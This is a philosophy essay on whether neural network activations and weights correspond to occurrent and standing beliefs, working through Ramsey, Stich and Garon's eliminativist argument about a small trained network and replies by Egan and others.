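# Occurrent thoughts in activations and standing beliefs in connection weights

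## Occurrent and standing beliefs, activations and weights

In philosophy of mind, to believe something is to take it to be true. This requires neither deep conviction nor reflection. People believe, for example, that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates two ways of having a belief with the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought comes to him now and then, when a colleague walks past in a plaid tie, and soon passes. It would be odd to say that he has no opinion about them in between. Harry has an *occurrent* belief while the thought is active in him. The belief he has all along, awake or asleep, is a *standing* belief, which many writers call a dispositional belief.

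Neural networks also hold information in two ways. Short-lived patterns of activity change with whatever the network is processing, while the strengths of the connections between units persist. One might therefore regard the activity patterns as the network's occurrent thoughts and the connection strengths as its standing beliefs. How well this works bears on an old dispute about whether beliefs exist.

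### What makes a belief occurrent

Harry's two ways of believing reflect a more general contrast between dispositions and occurrences. A dispositional statement concerns what is prone to happen in certain circumstances, whether or not it is happening now. For example, "salt dissolves in water" is true of the salt in a dry cupboard, even though that salt is not dissolving. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made this contrast central to the philosophy of mind. As Alston recounts in *Dispositions and Occurrences* (1971), Ryle set out to show that much of what passes as mental is dispositional and does not consist of private, "ghostly" happenings. Two centuries earlier, David Hume had treated beliefs mainly as occurrences.

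Alvin Goldman distinguished occurrent from standing wants and beliefs in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). For Goldman, an occurrent want is a conscious mental event, and a standing want is a disposition to have occurrent wants of that kind. For example, someone who wants to become a doctor still has that standing want while thinking about something else. Goldman argued that wants and beliefs cause actions, and that standing ones do so only by becoming active.

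Philosophers used the distinction freely after that but seldom examined it. Gary Bartlett examined it in *Occurrent States* (2018) and found that most writers presuppose one of two accounts of "occurrent", neither of which he thought adequate.

One account equates occurrent states with conscious states, as Goldman's wording suggests. But much mental activity seems to happen outside consciousness. When a driver deep in conversation brakes at a red light, her belief that red means stop guides her action. It would be strange to class that belief with her belief that Lima is in Peru, which plays no part in what she is doing, merely because she is conscious of neither.

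The other account takes standing states to be dispositions and occurrent states to be their manifestations. This distinction is awkward because an active belief can still involve dispositions. While Harry is thinking that the tie is hideous, for example, he is still disposed to refuse one as a present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that if believing something just is having a certain set of dispositions, then a passing thought, which only manifests them, may be the wrong kind of thing to count as a belief.

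Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are *active* states. This account covers the driver and leaves open what a standing belief is made of. It also lets us ask about a machine's occurrent beliefs without first deciding whether the machine is conscious. But we then have to say what counts as activity in a given system.

The label "dispositional belief" can mislead because it suggests dispositionalism, the theory that believing something consists in being disposed to act, think and feel as though it were true. Many philosophers reject that theory but accept that Harry keeps his opinion of ties while he is asleep. They think of a standing belief as a representation stored in memory, which becomes occurrent when the thinker retrieves it to use in reasoning or planning.

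Standing beliefs also differ from what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but could easily derive from what she already believes. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will readily agree that there are fewer than eleven, fewer than twelve, and so on without end. Nobody expects a brain or a computer to keep a separate record of each one, so whether beliefs are stored separately is a serious question only for those like Harry's, which a thinker has formed and kept.

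### Activations and weights

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit carries a number, its activation, and each connection has a strength, its weight. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, an influential statement of the approach that models thinking with such networks, gives the basic rule: the influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. In the most common designs the receiving unit adds up these influences and puts the total through a nonlinear function, for instance one that turns every negative total into zero. For a whole layer of units at once, this comes to

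h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of activations coming in, W is the table of weights (one row for each receiving unit), b is a list of constants called biases, f is the nonlinear function, and h is the list of activations that results. The list h is an *activation pattern*. Give the network a new input and x and h change, while W and b stay as they were. The weights and biases change only in training, when a learning procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts them by small steps until the outputs improve. Between the input units and the output units there are usually *hidden* units, and no one decides in advance what these should respond to; training settles it. "Knowledge in a connectionist system lies in its connection strengths", as Smolensky puts it, and he compares the weights to the program of an ordinary computer.

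A *localist* network is easy to interpret because one unit stands for dogs, another for fur, and the connection between them can be read as the network's record that dogs have fur. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, contrasts this case with *distributed* networks, in which no single unit or weight stands for something like dogs or fur. Smolensky's example is a model that learned the past tenses of English verbs. It represents the word "go" as a large pattern of activity over units that respond to fine phonetic details, such as a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it. The same units take part in the patterns for many other words.

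Distribution in the weights is harder to picture, so a toy example helps. A single unit classifies animals by whether they have fur. Its three inputs are (1, 1, 0) for dogs, (1, 0, 1) for cats and (0, 1, 1) for fish. Its weights are (2, −1, −1), its bias is zero, and a total above zero means "fur". Dogs give 2 − 1 = 1, cats give 2 − 1 = 1, and fish give −1 − 1 = −2, so the unit classifies all three correctly. The information that dogs have fur lies in the first two weights, but the first weight also affects the total for cats and the second also affects the total for fish.

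If the first weight drops from 2 to 0, the unit gets both dogs and cats wrong. If instead the second weight drops from −1 to −3, only the answer about dogs flips, because the total for cats stays at 1 and the total for fish falls from −2 to −4. So even with three weights, knowing that items share storage isn't enough to tell whether one of them can change alone, and in a network with billions of weights nobody can tell by looking at the weights.

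Present-day language models are neural networks called *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) describes each layer as adding something to a token's list and leaving the rest in place, so that the list works as a running store of what the model has computed about that token so far. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks make these additions. *Attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's, so that the list for "Jordan" can include the information that "Michael" came just before it. *Feed-forward blocks* work on one position at a time. They multiply the list by a weight matrix, apply a nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The model predicts the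 next token from the list at the last position. All the lists are activations, and the matrices inside the attention heads and feed-forward blocks are weights.

### The natural mapping

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) matches the distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes to the one between activations and weights. Occurrent attitudes are those active at a given time, and in a neural network the activations would encode them. Dispositional attitudes are mostly inactive but can become active, and the weights would encode them. Chalmers's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because he holds it even while he is asleep. When he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the judgment is occurrent. He prefers to use "belief" for the dispositional state and "judgment" for the occurrent one.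 He offers all this in passing, as a rough gloss, and does not argue for it.

Before there were language models, Egan suggested in 1995 that a network's learning history and connection strengths might explain its standing beliefs, and the current activity of its hidden units its occurrent ones. Researchers can now describe some of the mechanism. Beckmann gives an idealised example of a transformer completing the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head brings the information *Michael* to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix of a feed-forward block responds to the two names together and activates a *feature* for the man. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activation patterns that stands for some property or concept. The second matrix then adds what the model has learned to associate with him, such as playing basketball and having been a Chicago Bull. The basketball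 feature is active only during this run, but the association between Jordan and basketball remains in the weights even when the model is doing an unrelated task.

The strongest argument for the mapping is that weights persist when the network is idle, much as a person's beliefs persist during sleep. This persistence also explains how a thought can arise that was not in the input. Beckmann draws the same conclusion about occurrent and dispositional belief but leaves a careful exploration of it for later work.

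The distinction between occurrent and standing beliefs matches the one between activations and weights less closely than it seems to, however. On the warehouse picture, the same item is first in storage and then in use. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe models built by psychologists that work this way, in which a sentence-like string of symbols becomes active by moving from long-term memory into a small working memory. In a network, nothing moves from storage into use. The weights stay where they are and turn one activation pattern into another. A pattern is a list of numbers, and a weight matrix is a rule for turning one list into another. The network uses the same rule for Michael Jordan, Lima and everything else it has learned. An active thought might therefore be a distinct item even if the weights that produce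 it contain no distinct items.

Beckmann's example does not close this gap. In its simplest version a single weight links Jordan to basketball, and that weight would be an excellent candidate for a separate standing belief. But he uses this version to make the example easy to follow. In real models features seldom line up with single units, so the association holds between directions in activation space, and many weights contribute to it. It is also debatable whether the weights store facts at all. With W laid out as above, one can read the multiplication Wx as retrieving stored columns, each scaled by one of the inputs, or as checking the whole input against patterns held in the rows. The arithmetic is the same on both readings. Beckmann proposes a measurement that might separate retrieval from pattern-checking in practice. For each output feature, one would divide the largest weight from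 any single input feature by the sum of all the incoming weights, ignoring signs. A value near 1 would point to one fact triggering another, and a value near 0 to many inputs jointly shaping the result. He has not run the test, and until someone does, describing the weights as a list of facts is one reading among others.

Even if a network's standing beliefs are in some sense in its weights, the mapping leaves open whether they are there as separate items, which one could add, remove or use one at a time, or whether there is only one large state that produces different thoughts from different inputs. If there is only one large state, it is also an open question whether our ordinary idea of belief requires anything more.

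### Why the existence of beliefs might depend on the answer

We might explain why Sydney walked to the fridge by saying that she wanted a beer and thought there was one in there. *Folk psychology* is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and similar states. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as that there is beer in the fridge. The term "folk psychology" can mean either the commonplaces about the mind that people would accept if asked, or whatever knowledge in their heads enables them to make sense of one another. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that this ambiguity matters to the dispute over whether beliefs exist. Most parties to that dispute have treated folk psychology as a theory that postulates beliefs and desires, among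 other things.

Theories can be wrong about what exists, as early chemists were when they thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. *Eliminativism*, in the philosophy of mind, is the thesis that beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes don't exist either. Paul Churchland defended it in 1981, and Stephen Stich defended it in a 1983 book before moderating his view.

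Showing that a theory is mistaken does not show that the things it postulates don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets he spoke of did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the planets from phlogiston. One can ask whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to what the old theory postulated to be identified with it, but they concede that the answer will be a judgment call.

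Ramsey and colleagues describe what a thing must be like to count as a belief. Their thesis of *propositional modularity* says that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help cause further attitudes and behaviour. They think ordinary people are committed to all three parts of this thesis. For example, folk psychology generalises over meanings when it says that people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby, whatever else differs between them.

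As for discreteness, it makes good sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. Egan thinks beliefs probably never come or go strictly one at a time, because a man who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also stops believing that he has unplugged something. She still accepts the claim in outline, and her qualification does it little harm, because discreteness requires only that Henry can lose a small cluster of beliefs and keep the rest.

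The causal part of the claim also requires that one standing belief can affect a person's reasoning while another has no effect. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but according to folk psychology, there is normally a fact about which one he reasoned from. Perhaps he reasoned from his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel, though he had held it for weeks, played no part.

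A memory made of separate sentences would easily meet these demands. If the same weights store thousands of facts, it is much less clear what it would mean for the train belief to have an effect without the hotel belief. Ramsey and colleagues argue that this is impossible in networks of a certain kind, and that if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs. They defend only this conditional claim, and they note that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may take the argument as a reason to doubt that memory works that way.

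In 1990 that reader could reply that the networks were small and did very little, but large language models have made this reply harder to give. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one can predict a model's various outputs by assuming that a single state of belief underlies them. This assumption was not necessarily productive for early language models, but highly capable ones behave coherently enough for it to predict them well. The paper claims only that the assumption is predictive, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Folk psychology also predicts people well, and eliminativists have never taken that as proof that beliefs exist.

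## The 1990 argument that neither activations nor weights contain beliefs

In older psychological models of memory, individual beliefs are easy to locate. Ramsey and colleagues use the example of a *semantic network*, a kind of model from around 1970 in which each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest of the memory. When the model answers a question, activity spreads along the links, and the modeller can check which propositions it reached. A search might end without activating the proposition that cats have paws. The model's states can therefore be added or removed one at a time, and they can take part in some episodes of thinking but not others, as beliefs can in folk psychology.

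Ramsey and colleagues argue that some neural networks contain no beliefs. They describe a small network that has learned a few facts, consider what in it might be a belief, and reject each candidate.

### Which networks the argument covers

The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. One is that the network spreads its information so widely over its weights and biases that nobody can isolate the part that represents a given proposition, which excludes localist networks. Another is that its hidden units are *subsymbolic*, Smolensky's term for units that do not stand for properties such as having fur, either individually or in small groups.

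The remaining condition is that scientists offer the network as a model of thinking itself, in competition with models such as semantic networks. If a neural network merely shows how brain cells could implement a semantic network, as a chip implements a program, then the argument doesn't rule out beliefs, because one can identify them with the nodes of the semantic network. A critic can therefore accept everything Ramsey and colleagues claim about weights and reply that weights are the wrong level at which to look for beliefs.

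Their conclusion is also conditional on human memory being a network of this kind. Some critics objected that it could not be, because they doubted that such networks could learn hundreds of thousands of propositions or answer questions about propositions outside their training. They also pointed out that a person can easily learn a single fact by being told it, such as that the car keys are in the refrigerator, whereas the network would need extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues dispute some of this but think they don't have to, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true, and so "we win by default".

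That is logically correct, but a conditional with a false antecedent gives no reason to doubt that beliefs exist. The objection about single facts is also hard to set aside, because it concerns the feature the argument relies on. The harder it is to change one item in such a network, the more reason there is to think that the network has no beliefs, but this also makes it less plausible that human memory works the same way.

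### Networks A and B

Their example, Network A, has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output, which makes 64 + 4 = 68 weights. There are also 5 biases, one for each hidden unit and one for the output. Each input is a sentence about dogs, cats or fish, encoded as 16 bits. The first eight bits stand for the animal and the last eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111.

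Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones. They used backpropagation, a standard procedure that works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to adjust each weight. They stopped training when the output was above .9 for every true sentence and below .1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

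Network A classifies all sixteen sentences correctly, so in a clear sense it has stored information about them. But Ramsey and colleagues find no part of it that represents the proposition that dogs have fur. Many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each contributes to the answers for many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a part in a computation.

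They then trained Network B in the same way, but with one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". They found that its weights differed from Network A's throughout, and could not match any of the differences to the extra sentence. Stich had already made a similar point in *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988), about a network that answers yes when asked whether the hippie touched the debutante. In a model built from symbols, one can change the answer by adding a negation sign to one stored string, whereas retraining the network to answer no changes weights throughout the network.

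The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Training of this kind usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would normally have different weights throughout as well. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also changes many entries in the table of weights without changing any output, because the order of the units is arbitrary. To find out what changes the extra sentence requires, one would have to start from the trained Network A and add that sentence, which Ramsey and colleagues do not report doing.

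The sixteen sentences are also more regular than they seem. In the code, fur, paws, legs and fleas have four or more ones, while scales, fins and gills have two. All sixteen answers follow from the rule that dogs and cats have the properties with four or more ones and fish have the properties with two. The rule also gives the right answers for the two new sentences about cats. A network that had learned only this rule would pass every test. Nobody could remove only "Dogs have fur" from that network, or from a symbolic program that contained only the rule. So if the items in Network A are hard to separate, the reason may be the regularity of the facts rather than their storage in shared weights, and Henry's belief about the car keys doesn't follow from any such rule.

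### Losing one belief

Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology treats beliefs as discrete, and their main evidence is the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only where the keys are. They grant that nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without many other beliefs about cars, keys and refrigerators. Someone who comes to believe it may or may not also conclude that the keys are not in his jacket, and he could believe it for a long time while still looking for them in the bedroom. They claim that once the background beliefs are in place, one belief can change while the others stay the same.

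Taken literally, this claim is about what Henry believes before and after his nap, and it leaves open how much of his brain has changed. Networks B and A could stand for Henry before and after. They give the same answers for the original sixteen sentences, and if Network A classifies "Fish have eggs" as false, they differ only on that sentence, even though every weight can be different. To deny that this is a case of losing one belief, Ramsey and colleagues need the stronger claim that a belief must be an identifiable part of the network. Egan denies that this claim is part of folk psychology.

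### A hidden code in the weights

Some critics suggested that Network A does store its propositions separately, but not in an obvious way. They compared it to a computer running a word processor. The computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, so that a person looking through the memory could not find the sentence. Yet someone who understood the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others untouched.

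Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that such a code is impossible, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They reply only that critics have to show that one is likely. That was reasonable in 1990, when nobody had found one. But their argument therefore depends on a question that can be settled by examining networks, and their own example is already evidence against them in one respect.

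Number the input units from 1 to 16, so that units 9 to 16 code the property. Units 9 and 10 are at zero in all sixteen of the original sentences. "Fins" turns on units 13 and 14, while "eggs" turns on units 9, 10 and 13. For any one hidden unit, let s be its bias plus everything it receives from the units that code "fish", and let w₉ be the weight from input unit 9, and so on. The totals that reach the hidden unit are then

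"Fish have fins": s + w₁₃ + w₁₄

"Fish have eggs": s + w₉ + w₁₀ + w₁₃

Suppose we set w₉ equal to w₁₄ and w₁₀ to zero for each of the four hidden units in the trained Network A. The two totals become equal, so the output for "Fish have eggs" is above .9, as it is for "Fish have fins". The answers to the original sixteen sentences do not change, because the altered weights are multiplied by zero in each. "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs" come out false, as the corresponding sentences about fins do.

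One can therefore add the extra sentence to Network A by changing eight of 68 weights. The widespread differences between A and B came from how Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B, not from anything the new sentence required.

This is not a general code. The method works because "eggs" has two input units to itself, whereas every input unit that "Dogs have fur" turns on also serves other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues could also reply that the eight weights are a local record, which their conditions exclude. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a different network as a counterexample to the claim that whenever one representation is active, all the others stored in the same connections are active too. Determining whether the trained weights of large networks can be separated into distinct parts requires experiments that were not possible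 in 1990.

### The belief as an activation pattern

Another suggestion was that the belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values (21, 75, 73, 12), which can be read as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. If each sentence has its own point, the patterns seem to be the discrete, meaningful states that are missing from the weights.

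Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs cannot be patterns of activation, because beliefs last. Most of their readers will have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they had not thought about it that day. A pattern occurs only while the network is processing the relevant sentence. People also have an enormous number of beliefs at once, whereas a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time.

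This shows that standing beliefs are not activation patterns, but it leaves open whether occurrent beliefs are. Harry's thought about the tie also passes quickly, and nobody concludes that he didn't have it. A network with only one pattern at a time could still have several thoughts at once if a pattern can carry more than one content.

The suggestion has other problems that Ramsey and colleagues do not mention. Network A also produces a hidden pattern for "Fish have legs", which it then classifies as false, so producing the pattern for a sentence cannot be the same as believing it. Producing the pattern is at most like considering the sentence, and whether the network "believes" it also depends on the output.

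Two sentences can also share a hidden pattern, because the network is trained only to separate true sentences from false ones. With the eight altered weights, "Fish have eggs" and "Fish have fins" produce exactly the same pattern. If beliefs were these patterns, believing one of the sentences would be the same as believing the other.

### The belief as a disposition

A standing belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Network A is always disposed to arrive at (21, 75, 73, 12) when it receives "Dogs have fur", even while it is processing something else. The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like this to Ramsey and colleagues. Others added that the patterns could then be the occurrent beliefs.

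Ramsey and colleagues agree that these dispositions last but deny that they can act as separate causes. Their example is Inspector Clouseau's conclusion that the butler is lying. Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that Clouseau could have reached it from his belief about the train alone, from his belief about the hotel alone, or from both. He may also have drawn the conclusion some time ago and only be reporting it now.

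Suppose that a network like Network A answers "true" to the sentence that the butler is lying, and is also disposed to respond in certain ways to the sentences about the train and the hotel. According to Ramsey and colleagues, there is no obvious way to make sense of the claim that one of these other dispositions helped produce the answer about the butler, or that it did not. All three dispositions depend on the same weights, and all of those weights are present every time the network answers.

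However, Network A is a poor model of Clouseau because it classifies single sentences and doesn't reason from one to another. The closest it comes to inference is its correct answer about "Cats have legs". One could test whether this answer came from its training on "Dogs have legs", on "Cats have paws", or on both by retraining it without one of those sentences and seeing whether the answer changed.

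Andy Clark, another philosopher of mind, proposed a test of this kind for beliefs in general: a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted that way without it. Stich replied that the test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough on its own. If Clouseau had not believed that the train was out of service, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. His belief about the train could be the actual cause even though he would have reached the conclusion without it.

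In a semantic network, one can avoid this difficulty by checking which nodes were active. Ramsey and colleagues assume that a distributed network has nothing similar to check, but they look for the difference between the two beliefs only among the dispositions. If Clouseau thinks of the train but not the hotel while he is reasoning, the difference might lie in the patterns of activity during that reasoning. Network A could not show this, because it goes from a sentence to an answer in a single pass.

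### Separate or lasting, but not both

The replies about patterns and dispositions together form a dilemma. Folk psychology, as Ramsey and colleagues understand it, requires standing beliefs to be lasting and discrete, and nothing in Network A is both. Activation patterns can be discrete, but they disappear when the input changes. The dispositions last, but they all depend on the same weights and do not act one at a time.

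The dilemma assumes that one kind of state must do both jobs, as a stored string does in sentence-like models of memory. Egan sees no reason to require this of neural networks. She points out that symbolic models don't generally meet the requirement either, since they don't have a stored string for each of a person's standing beliefs and must treat many of them as dispositions. Her reply works well for the belief that there are fewer than eleven planets, which hardly anyone has stored. It works less well for Henry's belief about where his keys are, because a symbolic model would have a separate record of that.

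Later networks with a memory for recent activity seem to escape only part of the dilemma. In Network A, activity only flows forward, from input to output. A simple *recurrent* network copies the activations of its hidden units into a set of context units and feeds them back in with the next input. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) discusses one that Jeffrey Elman built to predict the next word in a sequence. Because the context forms part of the representation of each word, every occurrence of a word has a different internal representation. Recurrence therefore lets activity outlast its input, but it also makes it harder to say that the same pattern has occurred twice. *Long short-term memory* networks, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, can hold information for longer. They have memory cells with gates that control what enters, what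 leaves and what the cell forgets.

Subotić (2021), in *Zdravorazumska psihologija, eliminativizam i sadašnjost konekcionizma*, a paper in Serbian on folk psychology and present-day connectionism, argues that these newer networks do not strengthen the case for beliefs. She thinks the science of such networks does not need beliefs, although historians and anthropologists can keep using the word as a useful way of talking. As evidence, she describes two models with long short-term memory without mentioning beliefs. One generates dialogue, and the other classifies people's mental states from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. This is weak evidence, because engineers may have no reason to mention beliefs even if their models have them.

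But recurrence leaves most of the dilemma unresolved. A recurrent network can keep a trace of one sentence while it reads the next, so a pattern can outlast its input. The network still doesn't keep everything it has learned active at once. Most of what it has learned remains in its weights, which are as widely shared as those of Network A.

### From missing states to missing beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues give a further argument, which Jerry Fodor suggested to them. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind, about which one can make lawlike generalisations. Networks A and B both contain the information that dogs have fur, and so would any number of networks trained on slightly more or fewer sentences. Described in terms of units and weights, these networks have nothing in common that would support such a generalisation, and Ramsey and colleagues call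 them "a chaotically disjunctive set". However, all of them give an output above .9 for "Dogs have fur". The argument works only if what believers share has to be visible in the weights and cannot be a disposition that the weights give the network.

Even if human memory contains nothing that fits the folk description of a belief, it does not follow that there are no beliefs. Stich came to doubt in 1991 that anyone could supply the missing step, because it depends on what makes a word refer to something. On one theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits almost everything folk psychology claims about beliefs. Eliminativism then follows easily, but the theory also implies, absurdly, that if any scientific theory contains a few errors, the things it describes do not exist.

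William Lycan preferred a theory on which "belief" can refer to a real inner state even if people have been wrong about most of its properties. On that theory it is hard to see how anything could show that beliefs don't exist. The same reasoning would allow us to conclude that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues had expected the right theory to lie somewhere between Lycan's and one on which a word refers to nothing if most of what people believe about its referent is false. A year later Stich thought that no theory was right for such cases, because people have no clear intuitions about what a word refers to when the theory behind it is badly wrong. If so, and if folk psychology is as wrong as eliminativists think, the claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false.

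Stich also became less confident in the argument's starting premise. In his 1994 review, he complained that philosophers on every side, himself included, had tried to work out by reflection alone what folk psychology assumes about beliefs. He thought that finding out would take serious empirical work.

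## Physical, functional and dispositional distinctness of standing beliefs

Whether Network A has separate beliefs depends partly on what "separate" means. It could mean that different parts of the network store them, that one can be gained or lost without the other, or only that they make the network respond differently. Sentences on index cards are separate in all three ways, but two items in a network can be separate in one way and not in another.

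### Three kinds of distinctness

Two beliefs are *physically distinct* if different parts of the system realize them, that is, make it the case that the thinker has them. One can test for this by comparing the parts that each belief depends on. Two files on one disk are physically distinct because they occupy different blocks, even if each file's blocks are scattered across the disk. They can still function identically. If both are copies of the same letter, a computer with only the first copy will display and print exactly what it would with only the second.

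Two beliefs are *functionally distinct* if either can be added, removed or causally active without the other, even if they share parts. Suppose an engineer encodes two facts as separate weight matrices and adds the matrices together. Every weight in the sum now helps store both facts. If the inputs that call up the two facts are different enough, the network still recalls each fact correctly, and subtracting the first matrix removes the first fact and leaves the second. The facts are then functionally distinct, but they are not physically distinct because they share the same weights.

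Two beliefs are *dispositionally distinct* if they involve different dispositions to act, feel or infer, whatever produces those dispositions. A sugar cube's solubility and brittleness are different dispositions, because water triggers one and a hammer blow triggers the other, but both depend on how the same sugar crystals hold together. They can still change separately, since a little damp can soften the cube without stopping it from dissolving. A thermostat with one dial is a clearer example of functional inseparability. Set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when the room cools to 19 and off when the room warms to 21, and turning the dial moves both switching points together.

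| Case | Physically distinct | Functionally distinct | Dispositionally distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different files on one disk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two copies of one file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two facts summed in one matrix | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sugar cube's solubility and brittleness | No | Only partly | Yes |
| A thermostat's two switching points | No | No | Yes |

Functional distinctness also depends on which interventions on the system are allowed. If a program always deletes a document together with its backup, a user can't remove one without the other, but an engineer with access to the disk can. Ramsey and colleagues allow interventions like the engineer's, since they count a sentence in a word processor's memory as discrete if someone who knew enough about the system could erase only that sentence.

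A still more generous standard would make the test too easy to pass. Retraining every weight in a large network could probably change its answer to one question while preserving its answers to a long list of others. Few people would conclude that the network had stored the first answer separately. A useful test therefore has to restrict how one changes the weights, or check much more than a fixed list of answers.

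### Whether discrete beliefs need discrete parts

Ramsey and colleagues ask for functional distinctness that can be found in the system's own parts. They want each proposition to have an identifiable structure, which may be scattered across the system, and which can have an effect on one occasion and none on another.

Besides Clouseau, Ramsey and colleagues use the example of Alice, who went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could have brought her in, but according to folk psychology there is a fact about which one did, as with Clouseau's two beliefs. They think this makes sense only if Alice has two distinct states, one active and the other inert.

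Egan grants that folk psychology is committed to something like this but denies that the two states need separate parts. Ramsey and colleagues argue that since no identifiable part of Network A represents a given proposition, the network's representation of that proposition can't play a causal role. Egan points out that this follows only if a representation needs its own separate part of the network to cause anything, and they give no argument for that. They would have to show that representations spread over many units and weights have no effects, which few people who work with such networks believe.

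This is a good reply to the claim that distributed representations do nothing. But the Alice example also requires that one representation can have effects while another, spread over the same weights, has none.

In the second step, Egan supposes that the best theory of the network gives such representations no causal role. She argues that beliefs could still be discrete causes, because an item can be discrete in one theory without being discrete in a lower-level theory. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which is a distinct cause of the disease in molecular genetics. The collection of chemical structures that realizes the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but nobody concludes from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease.

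The principle is plausible, but Egan's example is a poor one for her purpose. Biochemists had known since the 1950s that sickle haemoglobin differs from normal haemoglobin in a single amino acid, and later work traced this to one changed letter in the DNA, yet Egan writes that there was as yet no biochemical description of the gene. The gene has its own stretch of DNA, which one can alter without altering the genes around it. So the example may show that a discrete cause need not belong to an important category in the lower-level theory, but it doesn't show that such a cause can lack parts of its own. The two facts summed in one matrix are better evidence for the latter.

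Egan also points out that nobody assumes each symbol in a sentence-like model of the mind corresponds to a discrete structure in the brain. If beliefs needed discrete parts at every level of description, even a mind that stored sentences could have no beliefs, depending on how its neurons were arranged.

Egan concludes that beliefs, in folk psychology, are inner causes with meanings, and that folk psychology includes no claim about what realizes them. By the age of six or seven, children can explain people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and there is no evidence that they have any view about how the mind stores beliefs. Adults largely agree about who believes what, even though they disagree or have no idea about what beliefs are made of. For Egan's purposes, beliefs could even be made of "mysterious soulstuff". On her account, folk psychology could still turn out to be false,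 but only through an extraordinary discovery, such as that most people are robots remotely controlled by Martians. Such robots might behave just like us, but their behaviour would not come from beliefs of their own.

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, turns a similar thought into a dilemma. If folk psychology requires only some architecture that implements discrete beliefs, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money, the requirement is too weak for a discovery about networks to refute it. If folk psychology requires an architecture that is itself divided into discrete beliefs, a discovery could refute it, but there is no good evidence that ordinary people are committed to anything so specific. Bogdan argues that introspection, for example, doesn't provide such evidence, because spontaneous thinking is mostly a rush of loosely connected, half-formed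 ideas.

These arguments make it doubtful that folk psychology requires physical distinctness, but they don't rule out a requirement of functional distinctness, which Egan accepts as part of the folk conception. If we couldn't remove Henry's belief about the car keys without also removing hundreds of unrelated beliefs, it would be odd to insist that the belief was discrete at a higher level. Egan expects that adjusting the weights of a distributed network can change single representations, even if it is hard to see how. Her evidence is the small network in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, in which one can add or delete a representation spread over several connections.

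One could object that such a network is not truly distributed, because the features that make its representations separable also give each one something the others don't share. The objection may be fair for a particular network. But if passing the test were enough to disqualify a network, distributed networks would lack separable beliefs by definition, and we could conclude nothing about human memory from that.

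### Beliefs that come and go in clusters

In Egan's version of Henry's story, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, and so he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. This clustering does not depend on shared weights. If Henry's memory consisted of sentences on cards and he worked out the rest when he needed it, destroying the card about the phone would still remove the other two beliefs. How many beliefs he loses also depends on what else he believes. If he also believed that he had unplugged a lamp, he would still believe that he had unplugged something.

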